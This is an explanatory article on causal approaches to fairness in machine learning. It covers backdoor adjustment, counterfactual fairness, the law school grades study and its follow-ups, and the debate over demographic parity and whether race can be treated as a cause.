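# Counterfactual and Backdoor Adjustment for Removing Bias from Deep Models

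## Causal graphs, backdoor adjustment and counterfactuals

Causal bias removal is a group of methods for keeping a sensitive attribute, such as race, sex or religion, from improperly influencing a machine-learning model's predictions. These methods start with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows between variables that shows how the attribute might influence the prediction. The two main operations are counterfactual comparison, which compares each input with a version in which the attribute is different, and backdoor adjustment, which averages the prediction over the values of a third variable. Both come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if something were changed, and most of their notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Since about 2016, researchers have applied them to text classifiers, vision models and, more recently, large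 language models.

Classifiers that predict a person's gender from a photograph can show the kind of bias these methods address. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) describes Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that such a classifier was more accurate for some skin tones than others. Deleting the attribute from the data is hardly an option here, because image datasets seldom have a column for skin tone and the information is in the pixels. Even where a column exists, deleting it may achieve little, because other attributes that correlate strongly with the missing one can stand in for it (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025, *CausalPre*).

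Comparing two groups' results does not show what causes a difference between them. In the University of California, Berkeley admissions records that Bickel and colleagues analysed in 1975, the admission rates of men and women differed by 14% in favour of men. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) draws the case as a graph with arrows from gender to the admission decision, from gender to the choice of department, and from department to the decision. A gap would appear if the committee marked women down for being women, or if women applied more often to departments that reject most applicants. Marking women down would be unlawful, while letting the choice of department affect admission might be acceptable. Plečko and Bareinboim show that purely statistical measures cannot distinguish such mechanisms, even with unlimited data.

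### Graphs and structural equations

A causal graph has no cycles, and each arrow in it means that one variable directly affects another. Behind the graph stands a set of structural equations, one per variable. With A for gender, D for department and Y for admission, the Berkeley graph corresponds to

D = f_D(A, U_D)

Y = f_Y(A, D, U_Y)

The U terms are hidden causes that differ from person to person. They cover everything else that affects a variable, from an applicant's taste in subjects to the quality of the essay. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and its descendants are the variables you can reach from it by following arrows forwards. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one. Without an arrow from A to Y, the function f_Y cannot contain A, so whoever drew the graph has ruled out direct discrimination before looking at any data.

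Department is a mediator in this graph, meaning that one variable affects another through it. A confounder (Z) affects both the input and the label, creating a non-causal association between them. Adjusting for a confounder removes that association, whereas adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect under study. We can't tell from the data alone whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator, so the graph has to come from knowledge of the subject.

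### Interventions and the backdoor formula

Ice cream sales and violent crime both rise in hot weather, so a month with low sales is probably a month with little crime. But closing every ice cream shop would not reduce crime. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) use this example in *The Effects of Interventions*, a textbook chapter, to distinguish conditioning from intervention. Selecting the low-sales months is conditioning, which gives P(y | x). Closing the shops is an intervention, do(x), which sets the variable from outside and removes every arrow into it from the causal graph, including the one from temperature. P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of Y in a population where everyone has X = x.

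Often nobody can intervene, but the graph may still allow a calculation from ordinary records. Take a graph in which Z affects both X and Y, and X affects Y. Removing the arrow Z → X changes neither how common each value of Z is nor how Y responds to X and Z together. It only makes Z independent of X. The result is the backdoor adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The ordinary conditional probability is P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x). Backdoor adjustment changes only the second factor, replacing P(z | x), the frequency of z among cases that look like x, with P(z), its overall frequency.

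In the textbook's example of 700 patients, 93% of the men and 73% of the women who took a drug recovered, against 87% of the men and 69% of the women who did not take it. The drug helps both sexes, but about 78% of all takers recovered, compared with 83% of non-takers, because three quarters of the takers were women, who recovered less often with or without the drug. Weighting the rates for men and women by their shares of all patients (357 men and 343 women) gives recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it. The drug therefore raises recovery by five percentage points, although the unadjusted rate was about five points lower for takers.

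The same arithmetic applies to a classifier. Let x be a piece of text, y the label, and z the author's gender, which is correlated with the label in the training data. Suppose P(y | x, z=1) = 0.9 and P(y | x, z=0) = 0.5. The two genders are equally common overall, so P(z=1) = 0.5, but most texts like x come from authors with z=1, so P(z=1 | x) = 0.8.

Ordinary prediction: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82

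Adjusted prediction: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The extra 0.12 comes from treating the text as a clue to gender and gender as a clue to the label. On new data from the same source, that clue still holds, so 0.82 is the better forecast and adjustment should lower accuracy somewhat. Adjustment helps under confounding shift, when the relationship between the confounder and the label changes between training and use, because the clue then misleads.

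A set of variables Z satisfies the backdoor criterion for X and Y, and is therefore suitable for adjustment, if it contains no descendant of X and blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow into X. These backdoor paths connect X and Y without carrying any influence of X. Descendants are excluded because X may act through them. If a drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, comparing patients with equal blood pressure after treatment hides some of the drug's effect. Conditioning on a common effect of two variables can also create an association between them that did not exist before. The original confounder need not be measured if other variables block its path. For example, if socioeconomic status affects who gets a drug, and affects recovery only through body weight, adjusting for weight is enough.

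### Counterfactuals in three steps

P(y | do(x)) describes a population, while a counterfactual describes what would have happened to one individual, such as a particular driver or text, if one variable had been different. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hypothetical car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of a certain race are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that sets prices by car colour will still charge them more.

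To put invented numbers on the story, let X be a score for how flashy the car is, U the driver's aggressiveness, and A equal to 1 for members of the group and 0 for everybody else:

X = 2A + U

Ŷ = 10X

Here Ŷ is the model's prediction of the driver's claims. A driver with A = 1 has a car that scores X = 5, so the prediction is 50. Computing the counterfactual takes three steps.

1. Infer the individual's hidden causes. From 5 = 2 × 1 + U it follows that U = 3.
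2. Change the attribute. Set A to 0 and leave U alone, since this is still the same driver.
3. Recompute. Now X = 3 and Ŷ = 30.

Race added 20 to the prediction, although the insurer never used race as an input. The formula Ŷ = 10(X − 2A) removes this effect by including race. It equals 10U, which is 30 for this driver whatever A is. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear version of their example, ordinary regression on both race and car colour is already equivalent to regression on aggressiveness, so leaving race out introduces the unfairness.

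The first step is the most vulnerable to error because U = 3 follows from an assumed equation for X. If the equation were X = A + U, the same driver would have U = 4 and a counterfactual prediction of 40. In richer models, the evidence does not determine a single value of U, so the first step gives a probability distribution over its possible values.

### Direct and indirect effects

A US appeals court wrote in 1996 that the central question in a job-discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of another race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same". Pearl (2013) expressed this test as a formula in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001. Let A be the protected attribute, which changes from 0 to 1, let M be the mediators, such as qualifications, and let M₀ and M₁ be the values M would take if A were 0 and 1.

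Total effect: E[Y₁] − E[Y₀]

Direct effect: E[Y with A = 1 and M = M₀] − E[Y₀]

Indirect effect: E[Y with A = 1 and M = M₁] − E[Y with A = 1 and M = M₀]

Suppose an employer hires 60% of male applicants (A = 0). If the employer treated these applicants as women with the same qualifications, it would hire 50%. If they also had the qualifications they would have acquired as women, it would hire 30%. The direct effect is −0.10, the indirect effect −0.20 and the total effect −0.30.

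The middle quantity takes the attribute from one world and the mediators from another, so no experiment can observe it. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) treats this as a key limitation of the approach and discusses substitutes that avoid it.

Definitions of the indirect effect also differ in the value at which they hold A while the mediators change. The version above holds A at 1, which makes the parts add up to the total effect, whereas Pearl holds it at 0. The choice makes no difference in a model without interactions, but it can matter a great deal otherwise. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the drug's total effect is 1 and its direct effect is 0. Its indirect effect is 1 by the formula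 above and 0 by Pearl's, because recovery requires both the drug and aspirin. Deep networks contain many such interactions, so a claim to have removed "the indirect effect" from one is hard to interpret without the formula.

A difference between groups may also include a spurious part, which arises from common causes of A and Y rather than from any effect of the attribute. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) includes a small hiring table in which the direct effect is −1/6, against women, and the spurious part is +1/6, in their favour. A plain comparison of hiring rates could miss both.

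### Three ways to draw a fairness problem

Most causal work on biased models starts from one of three small graphs. In the table, B stands for biased words in a text and C for the rest of its content.

| Graph | What it describes | Operation that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A → X → Ŷ | The attribute shapes the features that the model reads | Counterfactual: infer hidden causes, change A, recompute |
| X ← Z → Y | A third variable affects both the input and the label | Backdoor adjustment over Z |
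| B → Ŷ ← C | Biased words have their own arrow to the output | Estimate the effect of B and subtract it |

The insurer's case has the form A → X → Ŷ. A counterfactual shows how far the prediction depends on the attribute A, and the same graph suggests how to remove that dependence. A predictor is counterfactually fair if its prediction for an individual would have had the same distribution under another value of A. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor meets this definition if it uses only variables that are not descendants of A. For the insurer, the only such variable is aggressiveness, which nobody observes directly. With text, researchers often use a cruder method and swap "she" for "he".

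In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta (2017) predict where a Twitter user lives (Y) from the user's tweets (X). The graph is X ← Z → Y, where Z is the user's gender, which affects word choice and is associated with location in the training data. The backdoor formula applies once the classifier includes gender as an extra input. Strictly, though, the formula also needs an arrow from X to Y, because it estimates the effect of the input on the label, and what people tweet does not affect where they live. Landeiro and Culotta's use of the formula to make a classifier robust is sound, but the resulting number is not the effect of any possible intervention.

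Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, face the same difficulty with images. They suggest that the pixels cause human annotators to choose a label, so X → Y has a literal meaning for hand-labelled data. In the graph they prefer, however, the arrows run from hidden features of the scene, such as an animal's shape, to both the image and the label. Backdoor adjustment is hard to apply to this graph because those features are unobserved. Vision researchers who use it have tacitly reversed the arrow from the features to the image, treating the features as information that a model decodes from the image. This assumption may well be reasonable, but a drop in bias after adjustment does not confirm it.

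The graph with biased words describes the model's computation more than the world. A classifier might call a harmless comment toxic because it contains the name of a religion. One can estimate the effect B → Ŷ by running the model on the suspect words with the rest of the text blanked out, then remove some or all of this effect by subtracting it from the output for the full text. Since B is in the input, there is no need to infer hidden causes. The weakness is in choosing the words, because the same word may introduce bias in one sentence and provide necessary information in another, and subtraction removes both.

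### What backdoor adjustment leaves in place

Sometimes the confounder is the sensitive attribute A itself, which affects the text and is also associated with the label. In that case, averaging over A removes only some of its influence on the prediction.

Suppose the text x from the earlier calculation, with A replacing z, has an author with A = 1. Let x′ be what the same person would have written with A = 0. Suppose also that P(y | x′, A=1) = 0.6, that P(y | x′, A=0) = 0.2, and that 20% of the authors of texts like x′ have A = 1.

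| | Text x | Text x′ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Adjusted prediction | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Adjustment removes 0.24 of the difference, the part that came from an association the classifier had learned between the attribute and the label. The other 0.30 remains because the attribute affects the text and the text affects the prediction, along the path A → X → Ŷ. The intervention do(x) deletes the arrow from A to X only in the hypothetical population for which the formula computes a probability. In the real population, the attribute still influences what authors write, and the classifier receives that text.

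If the attribute A has no parents in the graph, it has no backdoor paths, so P(ŷ | do(a)) equals P(ŷ | a). All of the association between A and the prediction ŷ is then an effect of A, and reducing it means changing something along the forward path from A to ŷ.

Whether the remaining 0.30 is unfair is a separate question. Zheng and colleagues call an attribute admissible if the sensitive attribute affects it but it may still legitimately influence the outcome. In their example, a dataset on hiring for manual labour, physical strength is admissible, but the data are biased because men are more likely to get the job regardless of strength. A method that cut every path from sex to hiring would also discard strength.

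### Effects in the world and effects inside a model

The graph needs separate nodes for the label Y and the prediction Ŷ. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a loan. Race (A) may affect whether a client defaults (Y), for instance because prejudiced employers turn the client down for jobs. A bank that forecast defaults perfectly would reproduce this real-world effect, A → Y, exactly. Its model would therefore fail the test of counterfactual fairness, despite being accurate and having no fault in its training.

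*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) puts the true outcome Y and the prediction Ŷ in one graph and compares them path by path. Under the definition it adopts, a causally fair predictor must also give the attribute the same effect on Ŷ as it has on Y along the permitted paths, so a model that exaggerates an acceptable difference between groups would not be causally fair.

Effects inside a model are much easier to measure, because an experimenter can change a word, run the model again and compare the two outputs. The experimenter chose the change, so nothing confounds it. But the comparison shows little beyond how the model responds to that edit. If someone replaces "she" with "he" in a biography that mentions a women's college, probably no man would have written the resulting text, and the model may still infer the author's sex from the name of the college. Working out what the author would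 have written as a man, with different schooling and different wording, would require structural equations for how sex affects a person's life and writing.

### Measures of bias

Four measures recur in this literature.

- The counterfactual gap is the average change in a model's output between an input and its version with the sensitive attribute changed. Researchers usually take absolute values, since a rise of 0.2 on one text would otherwise cancel a fall of 0.2 on another.
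- Demographic parity requires that groups receive positive predictions at equal rates: P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1).
- Equalized odds requires that groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model labels positive, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it labels positive.
- The false positive rate by group is useful alone where a false alarm is the main harm, as when a filter blocks innocent comments.

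A model can score perfectly on one of these criteria and badly on another. Suppose a toxicity filter reads 100 comments that mention group 0, of which 50 are toxic, and 100 that mention group 1, of which 20 are toxic. A flawless filter that ignores the group's name flags 50 and 20. It has no false positives, satisfies equalized odds and has a counterfactual gap of zero, but its flagging rates differ by 30 percentage points. To reach demographic parity while still catching every toxic comment, the filter could also flag 30 harmless comments that mention group 1. It would then flag 50% of the comments for each group, but the false positive rate for group 1 would rise to 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, while the rate for group 0 would stay at zero.

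Decisions can also satisfy demographic parity while openly discriminating. If half of each sex has a degree and sex does not affect who gets one, an employer who hires the men with a degree and the women without one hires 50% of each sex. Yet changing only an applicant's sex reverses every decision, so the counterfactual gap is 1, the largest possible. Plečko and Bareinboim prove more generally that training a model until the difference between groups is zero almost never ensures that its direct, indirect and spurious effects are well-behaved.

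Equalized odds and false positive rates are reliable measures of fairness only if the labels are correct. In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a city predicts crime from arrest records, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests. A person labelled zero may have committed a crime without being caught. Equalizing error rates against these labels would not remove the effect of uneven policing.

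## Law school grades: counterfactual fairness with race and sex as causes

The insurer example used an invented equation. Kusner and colleagues then tried their definition of counterfactual fairness on real records from a survey by the Law School Admission Council, which runs the entrance exam for American law schools. The survey covers 21,790 students at 163 schools and records each student's race, sex, exam score (LSAT), grade-point average from before law school (GPA) and average grade in the first year (FYA). A school might want to predict an applicant's FYA from the other variables without race or sex influencing the prediction.

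### The graph and the hidden variable

Kusner and colleagues believe that race and sex bias all three academic measures, so their graph has arrows from race and from sex to GPA, LSAT and FYA. A hidden variable K, for the student's knowledge, also has an arrow to each of the three. With R for race and S for sex, the model is

K ~ Normal(0, 1)

GPA ~ Normal(b_G + w_GK K + w_GR R + w_GS S, σ_G)

LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b_L + w_LK K + w_LR R + w_LS S))

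FYA ~ Normal(w_FK K + w_FR R + w_FS S, 1)

The symbol ~ means "has the distribution", and the Poisson distribution describes counts. Fitting the model to the survey gives the weights w and the constants b and σ_G. The model has no arrow from GPA or LSAT to FYA, so once you know K, race and sex, the LSAT score does not help predict first-year grades.

The first line is the most open to dispute. It gives K the same distribution in every group, so the model attributes every difference between group averages to the effects of race and sex, and a predictor that uses only K leaves those differences out. But if unequal schools leave some groups less prepared, K is closer to how much a student knows compared with other students of the same race and sex, and cannot be knowledge in the ordinary sense.

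### The definition and the non-descendant result

Let A be the sensitive attribute (here race and sex together), X the other observed features and U the hidden causes. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every record (x, a), every prediction y and every other possible value a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ means "with A set to a′". Both sides condition on the student's actual record and differ only in the value they set A to. The left side uses the student's actual race or sex, and the right side describes the same student with a different one.

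The proof that a predictor meets this definition if it uses only non-descendants of A follows the three steps for computing a counterfactual.

1. Write the predictor as Ŷ = g(W), where W contains no descendant of A.
2. Infer U from the student's record. Both sides of the definition use the same record, so they share one distribution of U.
3. Set A to a′. This replaces the equation for A and no other. The equations for W and for the causes of W do not contain A, because otherwise W would be a descendant of A.
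4. Recompute. For each value of U, W is the same as before, and so is g(W). Averaging over the shared distribution of U gives the same distribution of predictions on both sides.

Hidden causes have no arrows into them, so they are non-descendants too, and the predictor may use K.

A predictor can use descendants of race and still be counterfactually fair. The insurer's formula 10(X − 2A) uses car colour, X, which is a descendant of race, A, but the formula is fair because the −2A term cancels the effect of race on X. A fair predictor also doesn't have to be accurate, since one that gives everyone the same grade meets the definition.

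Because the definition compares a student with a counterfactual version of the same student, it does not require equal treatment of two students with equal scores. Suppose that membership of one group lowers LSAT scores by four points, and that two applicants, one from that group and one from another, both score 160. A counterfactually fair predictor adds the four points back for the applicant from the first group and predicts a higher grade for that applicant. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they show that A generally does affect the prediction when comparing different people who share the same X.

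They also considered a weaker requirement, that the average prediction be the same under do(a) and do(a′). They rejected it because it could be met even if half of the individuals were heavily disadvantaged by their race while the other half benefited.

### Three levels of assumption and their cost

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a fair predictor, each assuming more than the last. Level 1 uses only observed features that are not descendants of A, so the analyst must identify those features but needs no equations. The law school data contain no such feature. Level 2 adds hidden variables with assumed distributions, as in the model above. The resulting predictor, Fair K, infers K from a student's GPA, LSAT, race and sex, then predicts FYA from K alone.

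Level 3 assumes equations in which an error term simply adds to the influence of race and sex:

GPA = b_G + w_GR R + w_GS S + ε_G

LSAT = b_L + w_LR R + w_LS S + ε_L

Regressing GPA and LSAT on race and sex leaves two residuals for each student, which serve as the estimates of ε. The predictor Fair Add uses only these residuals. For comparison, Kusner and colleagues trained two ordinary predictors. They measured root mean squared error (RMSE) on a held-out fifth of the students, where lower is better.

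| Predictor | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Inferred K | 0.929 |

Regression on race and car colour was fair for the insurer, but the same approach is unfair here because race directly affects the outcome in the law school graph, and the full regression reproduces that effect. Fair Add has a lower error than Fair K because its stronger assumptions give an exact value for each error term, whereas Fair K's Level 2 assumptions give only a distribution for K.

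RMSE is 5% higher for Fair Add and 6% higher for Fair K than for the full predictor. No predictor does well on these data, so even a small increase in RMSE can remove much of the predictive value. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison on 20,412 of the students, with race as the only sensitive attribute, and added a constant predictor that gives everyone the same grade. The RMSE was 0.952 for the constant predictor, 0.896 for the full predictor and 0.932 for the fair predictor that uses K. The full predictor therefore reduces squared error by 11% relative to the constant, while the fair one reduces it by 4%, losing nearly two thirds of the records' predictive value by that measure.

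To test whether the two ordinary predictors were fair, Kusner and colleagues assumed the Level 2 model was true. They used it to generate students, changed the students' race or sex, and compared the distributions of predicted grades. Changing race shifted both predictors' distributions, though the shift was smaller for the unaware predictor. Changing sex made almost no difference, because sex barely affects GPA or LSAT in the fitted model. Fair K would necessarily pass this test, because it relies on the same model used to generate the students. Kusner and colleagues argue that researchers usually assess causal methods in simulations where the assumptions hold. That is a reasonable defence of the algorithm, but it doesn't establish whether the model describes real law students.

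### Same data, different counterfactuals

Even with the right graph, the data do not determine what would have happened to an individual. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) shows why with an example that is easily adapted to exam scores. Suppose LSAT scores are normally distributed in two groups, and a student in group 0 scores two standard deviations above that group's average. The two distributions do not determine what this student would have scored as a member of group 1.

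Let ρ be the correlation between a person's scores in the two worlds. If ρ = 1, the student would again have been two standard deviations above the group average. If ρ = 0.5, the expected position is one standard deviation above it, with considerable spread. If ρ = 0, the actual score gives no information about the counterfactual one. Nobody takes the exam both as a member of group 0 and as a member of group 1, so every value of ρ fits the same records. Even a randomised experiment, if one were possible, would reveal only the distribution of scores in each group.

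The Level 3 equations assume ρ = 1, because they contain one ε_L per student, which stays the same when race changes. If the error were different in each world, the residuals in Fair Add would no longer be free of race at the individual level, though the predictor and its RMSE would be the same. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are "in general unfalsifiable even if interventional data for all variables is available". They suggest requiring approximate fairness under several rival models at once. Silva wants more work on ranges of counterfactual outcomes compatible with the data.

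Mistakes in the graph can also bring bias back. In an example from Ma and colleagues, race affects education, education affects salary, and salary affects the type of car a person buys. An analyst who reverses the last arrow will treat the car as a cause of salary that race does not influence, and will let the predictor use it. When Ma and colleagues tested this error with Kusner's method on synthetic data, reversing the arrows lowered RMSE from 1.34 to 1.30 but raised the distance between predictions under different values of the sensitive attribute from 3.07 to 3.79. Selecting a graph by predictive error would therefore have favored the incorrect one.

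### Partially known graphs

Without strong assumptions, causal discovery algorithms can only narrow the graph down from data to a class of graphs that imply the same conditional independencies, leaving the direction of some edges unknown. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts features by whether they descend from the protected attribute A in every graph of the class (definite descendants), in only some (possible descendants), or in none (definite non-descendants). It gives an efficient algorithm for telling these apart. A cautious predictor uses only definite non-descendants, while a relaxed version also uses possible descendants and allows some unfairness.

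If nothing in the graph causes A, the class contains no possible descendants. The analyst can then select exactly the features the true graph would allow, without knowing the rest of the graph. Assuming that A has no causes is reasonable for sex, which schooling and salary do not cause. The method also assumes no hidden confounders and no selection bias.

In the causal graph the algorithm learned from the records of 395 mathematics pupils, sex influenced study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Removing sex and these four features from the predictor reduced the counterfactual gap from 0.761 grade points to zero and raised the RMSE from 3.49 to 3.509. The zero gap depends on the learned graph being correct, because the same graph was used to generate the counterfactuals.

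The increase in error was so small because the four features added little to the prediction. On random synthetic graphs with ten variables, the cautious predictor had an RMSE of 1.137, compared with 0.621 for the full predictor. A predictor built using the true graph still had an RMSE of 1.065, so most of the increase came from excluding descendants of A and only a small part from not knowing the graph.

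### Representations that keep every feature

Discarding the descendants of race and sex leaves little information for prediction when nearly every feature is a descendant. In *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023) instead combine each person's features with their counterfactual version, using a function that ignores the order of its inputs, such as the average. The insurer's driver had a car score of 5 and would have had 3 with a different race, so the average is 4. The counterfactual driver, who starts with a score of 3, gets the same average. The representation consists of this average and the inferred hidden causes, and they prove that any predictor trained on it is counterfactually fair.

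The proof takes the causal model as given. If the model is exact, the hidden causes already determine both versions of the features, so averaging the two versions adds no information. The practical gain probably comes from neural networks recovering the hidden causes imperfectly, which leaves useful information in the original features but can also let bias through.

Zuo, Khalili and Zhang tested the method on the Adult dataset, predicting from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. An unconstrained classifier was 81.4% accurate and had a counterfactual gap of 0.234. Using only non-descendants reduced accuracy to 76.0%. The averaged representation reached 79.5% accuracy with a gap of 0.013.

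On the law school data, again with sex as the attribute, how much the gap shrank depended on which network inferred the hidden causes. One network reduced it from 0.135 to 0.066, and the other only from 0.134 to 0.108. Mean squared error hardly changed with either. Much of the bias remained, since the gap should be zero under the theorem.

### Networks that learn the hidden causes

When there are many features and no credible equations relating them, a neural network can learn a stand-in for U. An encoder compresses each record into a short code, and a decoder reconstructs the record from the code and A. Changing A before decoding produces a counterfactual record. This works only if the code contains no information about A, because otherwise the decoder can use the original sex or race encoded there instead of the new value.

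Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness*, enforce this with an adversary, a second network that is trained to predict A from the code while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. They then train the predictor with a penalty for treating a record and its counterfactual differently. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, with race as the attribute, accuracy fell from 67.12% to 66.73%. Their measure of unfairness, the average squared difference in log-odds between the predictions for a record and its counterfactual, fell from 0.0118 to 0.0001.

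The counterfactuals in that measurement came from the trained network, so Grari and colleagues also simulated an insurance market in which they knew each customer's true counterfactuals. Measured against these, unfairness fell from 0.1838 to 0.0014, so the learned code had captured the information it needed. Accuracy fell from 99.49% to 93.19%, a much larger drop than on the real data. In the simulation, the sensitive attribute is the policyholder's age, which directly affects the cost of claims.

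Ma and colleagues built a similar system, CLAIRE, for cases where the causal graph is unknown. It generates counterfactual records with an encoder and decoder, and penalises reliance on features whose relationship with the label differs between groups, such as the car in the salary example. They concede that full counterfactual fairness is impossible without any causal model. CLAIRE assumes that nothing causes the sensitive attribute, and that the relationship between the label and its direct causes is the same in every group.

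*Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the attribute has no causes. Its method, EXOC, adds a hidden variable that influences both the attribute and the outcome, and a setting that controls the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. In the table, "distance" is the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much the distribution of predictions changes when race changes.

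| Predictor | RMSE, Ma and colleagues | Distance, Ma and colleagues | RMSE, Tian and colleagues | Distance, Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.952 | 0 | 0.940 | 0 |
| Full | 0.896 | 259.7 | 0.883 | 574.0 |
| Unaware | 0.909 | 39.1 | 0.917 | 48.7 |
| Fair K | 0.932 | 4.31 | 0.904 | 5.34 |
| CLAIRE | 0.910 | 4.29 | 0.910 | 7.89 |
| EXOC | – | – | 0.902 | 4.74 |

Both teams used the law school data with race as the attribute, but their results for the older methods differ. Fair K is less accurate than the unaware predictor in one comparison and more accurate in the other, while CLAIRE is marginally fairer than Fair K in the first and clearly less fair in the second. One likely reason is that Ma and colleagues took their counterfactuals from Kusner's Level 2 model, while Tian and colleagues generated theirs with a neural network. The small lead each team reports for its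 own method may disappear under a different causal model. Both comparisons show a large gap between the fair predictors and the ordinary ones.

### Does counterfactual fairness amount to demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that a simpler criterion, demographic parity, achieves the same result, which would make all this modelling unnecessary. For numerical predictions, demographic parity requires the same distribution of predictions in each group, and checking this doesn't require a causal graph.

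They argue that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. The hidden causes are independent of A, as K is in the law school model, and a fair prediction varies with those causes but does not change when A is set to a different value. The predictions therefore have the same distribution in every group.

Kusner and colleagues had already noted a more limited version of this link. Demographic parity follows when a person's record determines the hidden causes exactly, as at Level 3. If the record gives only a distribution for them, as it does for K, predictions may still differ somewhat between groups.

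For the other direction, we start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define its output to be the hidden cause u. Demographic parity makes u independent of A. A new predictor that returns u does not use A, so changing A leaves its output unchanged, and it is counterfactually fair in the causal model we just constructed.

Silva, who is also one of the authors of the 2017 paper, replies that calling a number a hidden cause does not make it one. The counterexample uses the correlation ρ. Let the predictor give each student's position within their own group,

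Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A

where μ_A and σ_A are the group's mean and standard deviation. The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds whatever ρ is. The student who is two standard deviations above average gets Ŷ = 2. With a different A, the prediction would have had mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ². This equals 2 for certain only if ρ = 1. With ρ = 0.5 it centres on 1, and the predictor is not counterfactually fair.

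Rosenblatt and Witter recommend several simple algorithms, one of which rescales scores within groups by the same formula, apart from a common shift and scale. They report that two such algorithms outperformed the three levels of Kusner and colleagues in fairness, accuracy and speed. However, their Level 1 predictor keeps every feature except race and sex, which weakens the comparison. Silva objects that this is the unaware predictor, which counterfactual fairness was meant to replace.

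The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than their titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter accept that demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness once a causal model is fixed, and they say their theorem applies when the analyst is free to choose the model. But a model chosen to make a predictor count as counterfactually fair is not evidence of how race affects anyone's grades. Silva therefore has the stronger argument about whether a real predictor is counterfactually fair.

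Demographic parity therefore implies counterfactual fairness only with an added assumption about individuals, such as a single error term that stays the same in every world. The converse requires A to be independent of whatever the predictor uses, which can fail when A has causes. For instance, place of origin affects religion, so a predictor that uses place of origin may be counterfactually fair with respect to religion and still give religious groups different predictions. Kusner and colleagues would answer that place of origin should then also count as a sensitive attribute.

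Selection can also break the independence. The law school survey covers only admitted students. If race lowers one group's exam scores, its members need a higher K to reach the same score. K may then differ between groups among admitted students, even if it did not differ among applicants.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, identify the group criterion that corresponds to counterfactual fairness in each of three causal settings. Counterfactual fairness corresponds to demographic parity under measurement error, equalized odds under selection on the label, and calibration under selection on the predictors. Calibration requires a given score to imply the same chance of the outcome in every group.

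Suppose there is selection on the label, so that whether a person enters the dataset depends on the outcome and on A. Selection then links A to the outcome, and through the outcome to features that A does not affect. Among people with the same outcome, A and those features are no longer linked, so a predictor that uses only those features has equal error rates across groups, though its overall prediction rates may differ. Veitch and colleagues had an earlier result of the same form. Lemberger and Saillenfest summarise it in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, writing that the causal structure behind the data determines which independence relations a counterfactually invariant predictor obeys, and that these relations can serve as a test.

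Group criteria are therefore most useful for detecting violations of counterfactual fairness. If A is independent of the hidden causes and predictions still differ between groups, we can conclude that the predictor is not counterfactually fair without estimating any counterfactuals. Equal predictions across groups are much weaker evidence that the predictor is counterfactually fair.

### Can race be a cause?

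A deeper objection is that the counterfactual may make no sense. The law school model predicts the grades a student would have had with the same K but a different race. In 2019 the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that this treats race as a separate trait that can change while the rest of the person stays fixed. On Kohler-Hausmann's view, race is a social category, and the schools, neighbourhoods and treatment that go with it are part of belonging to that category. Without them, only skin colour or ancestry remains, which is not what makes racial discrimination wrong.

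Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu made a similar case about sex in 2020. They argued that drawing an arrow from sex to choice of department assumes that the two are separate and that one acts on the other. If a pattern of choices is partly what being a woman means in a society, the arrow misdescribes the relationship, and so does any division into direct and indirect effects. According to Rosenblatt and Witter, Kasirzadeh and Smart reached a related conclusion in 2021, that counterfactual fairness may need an "incoherent theory" of social categories.

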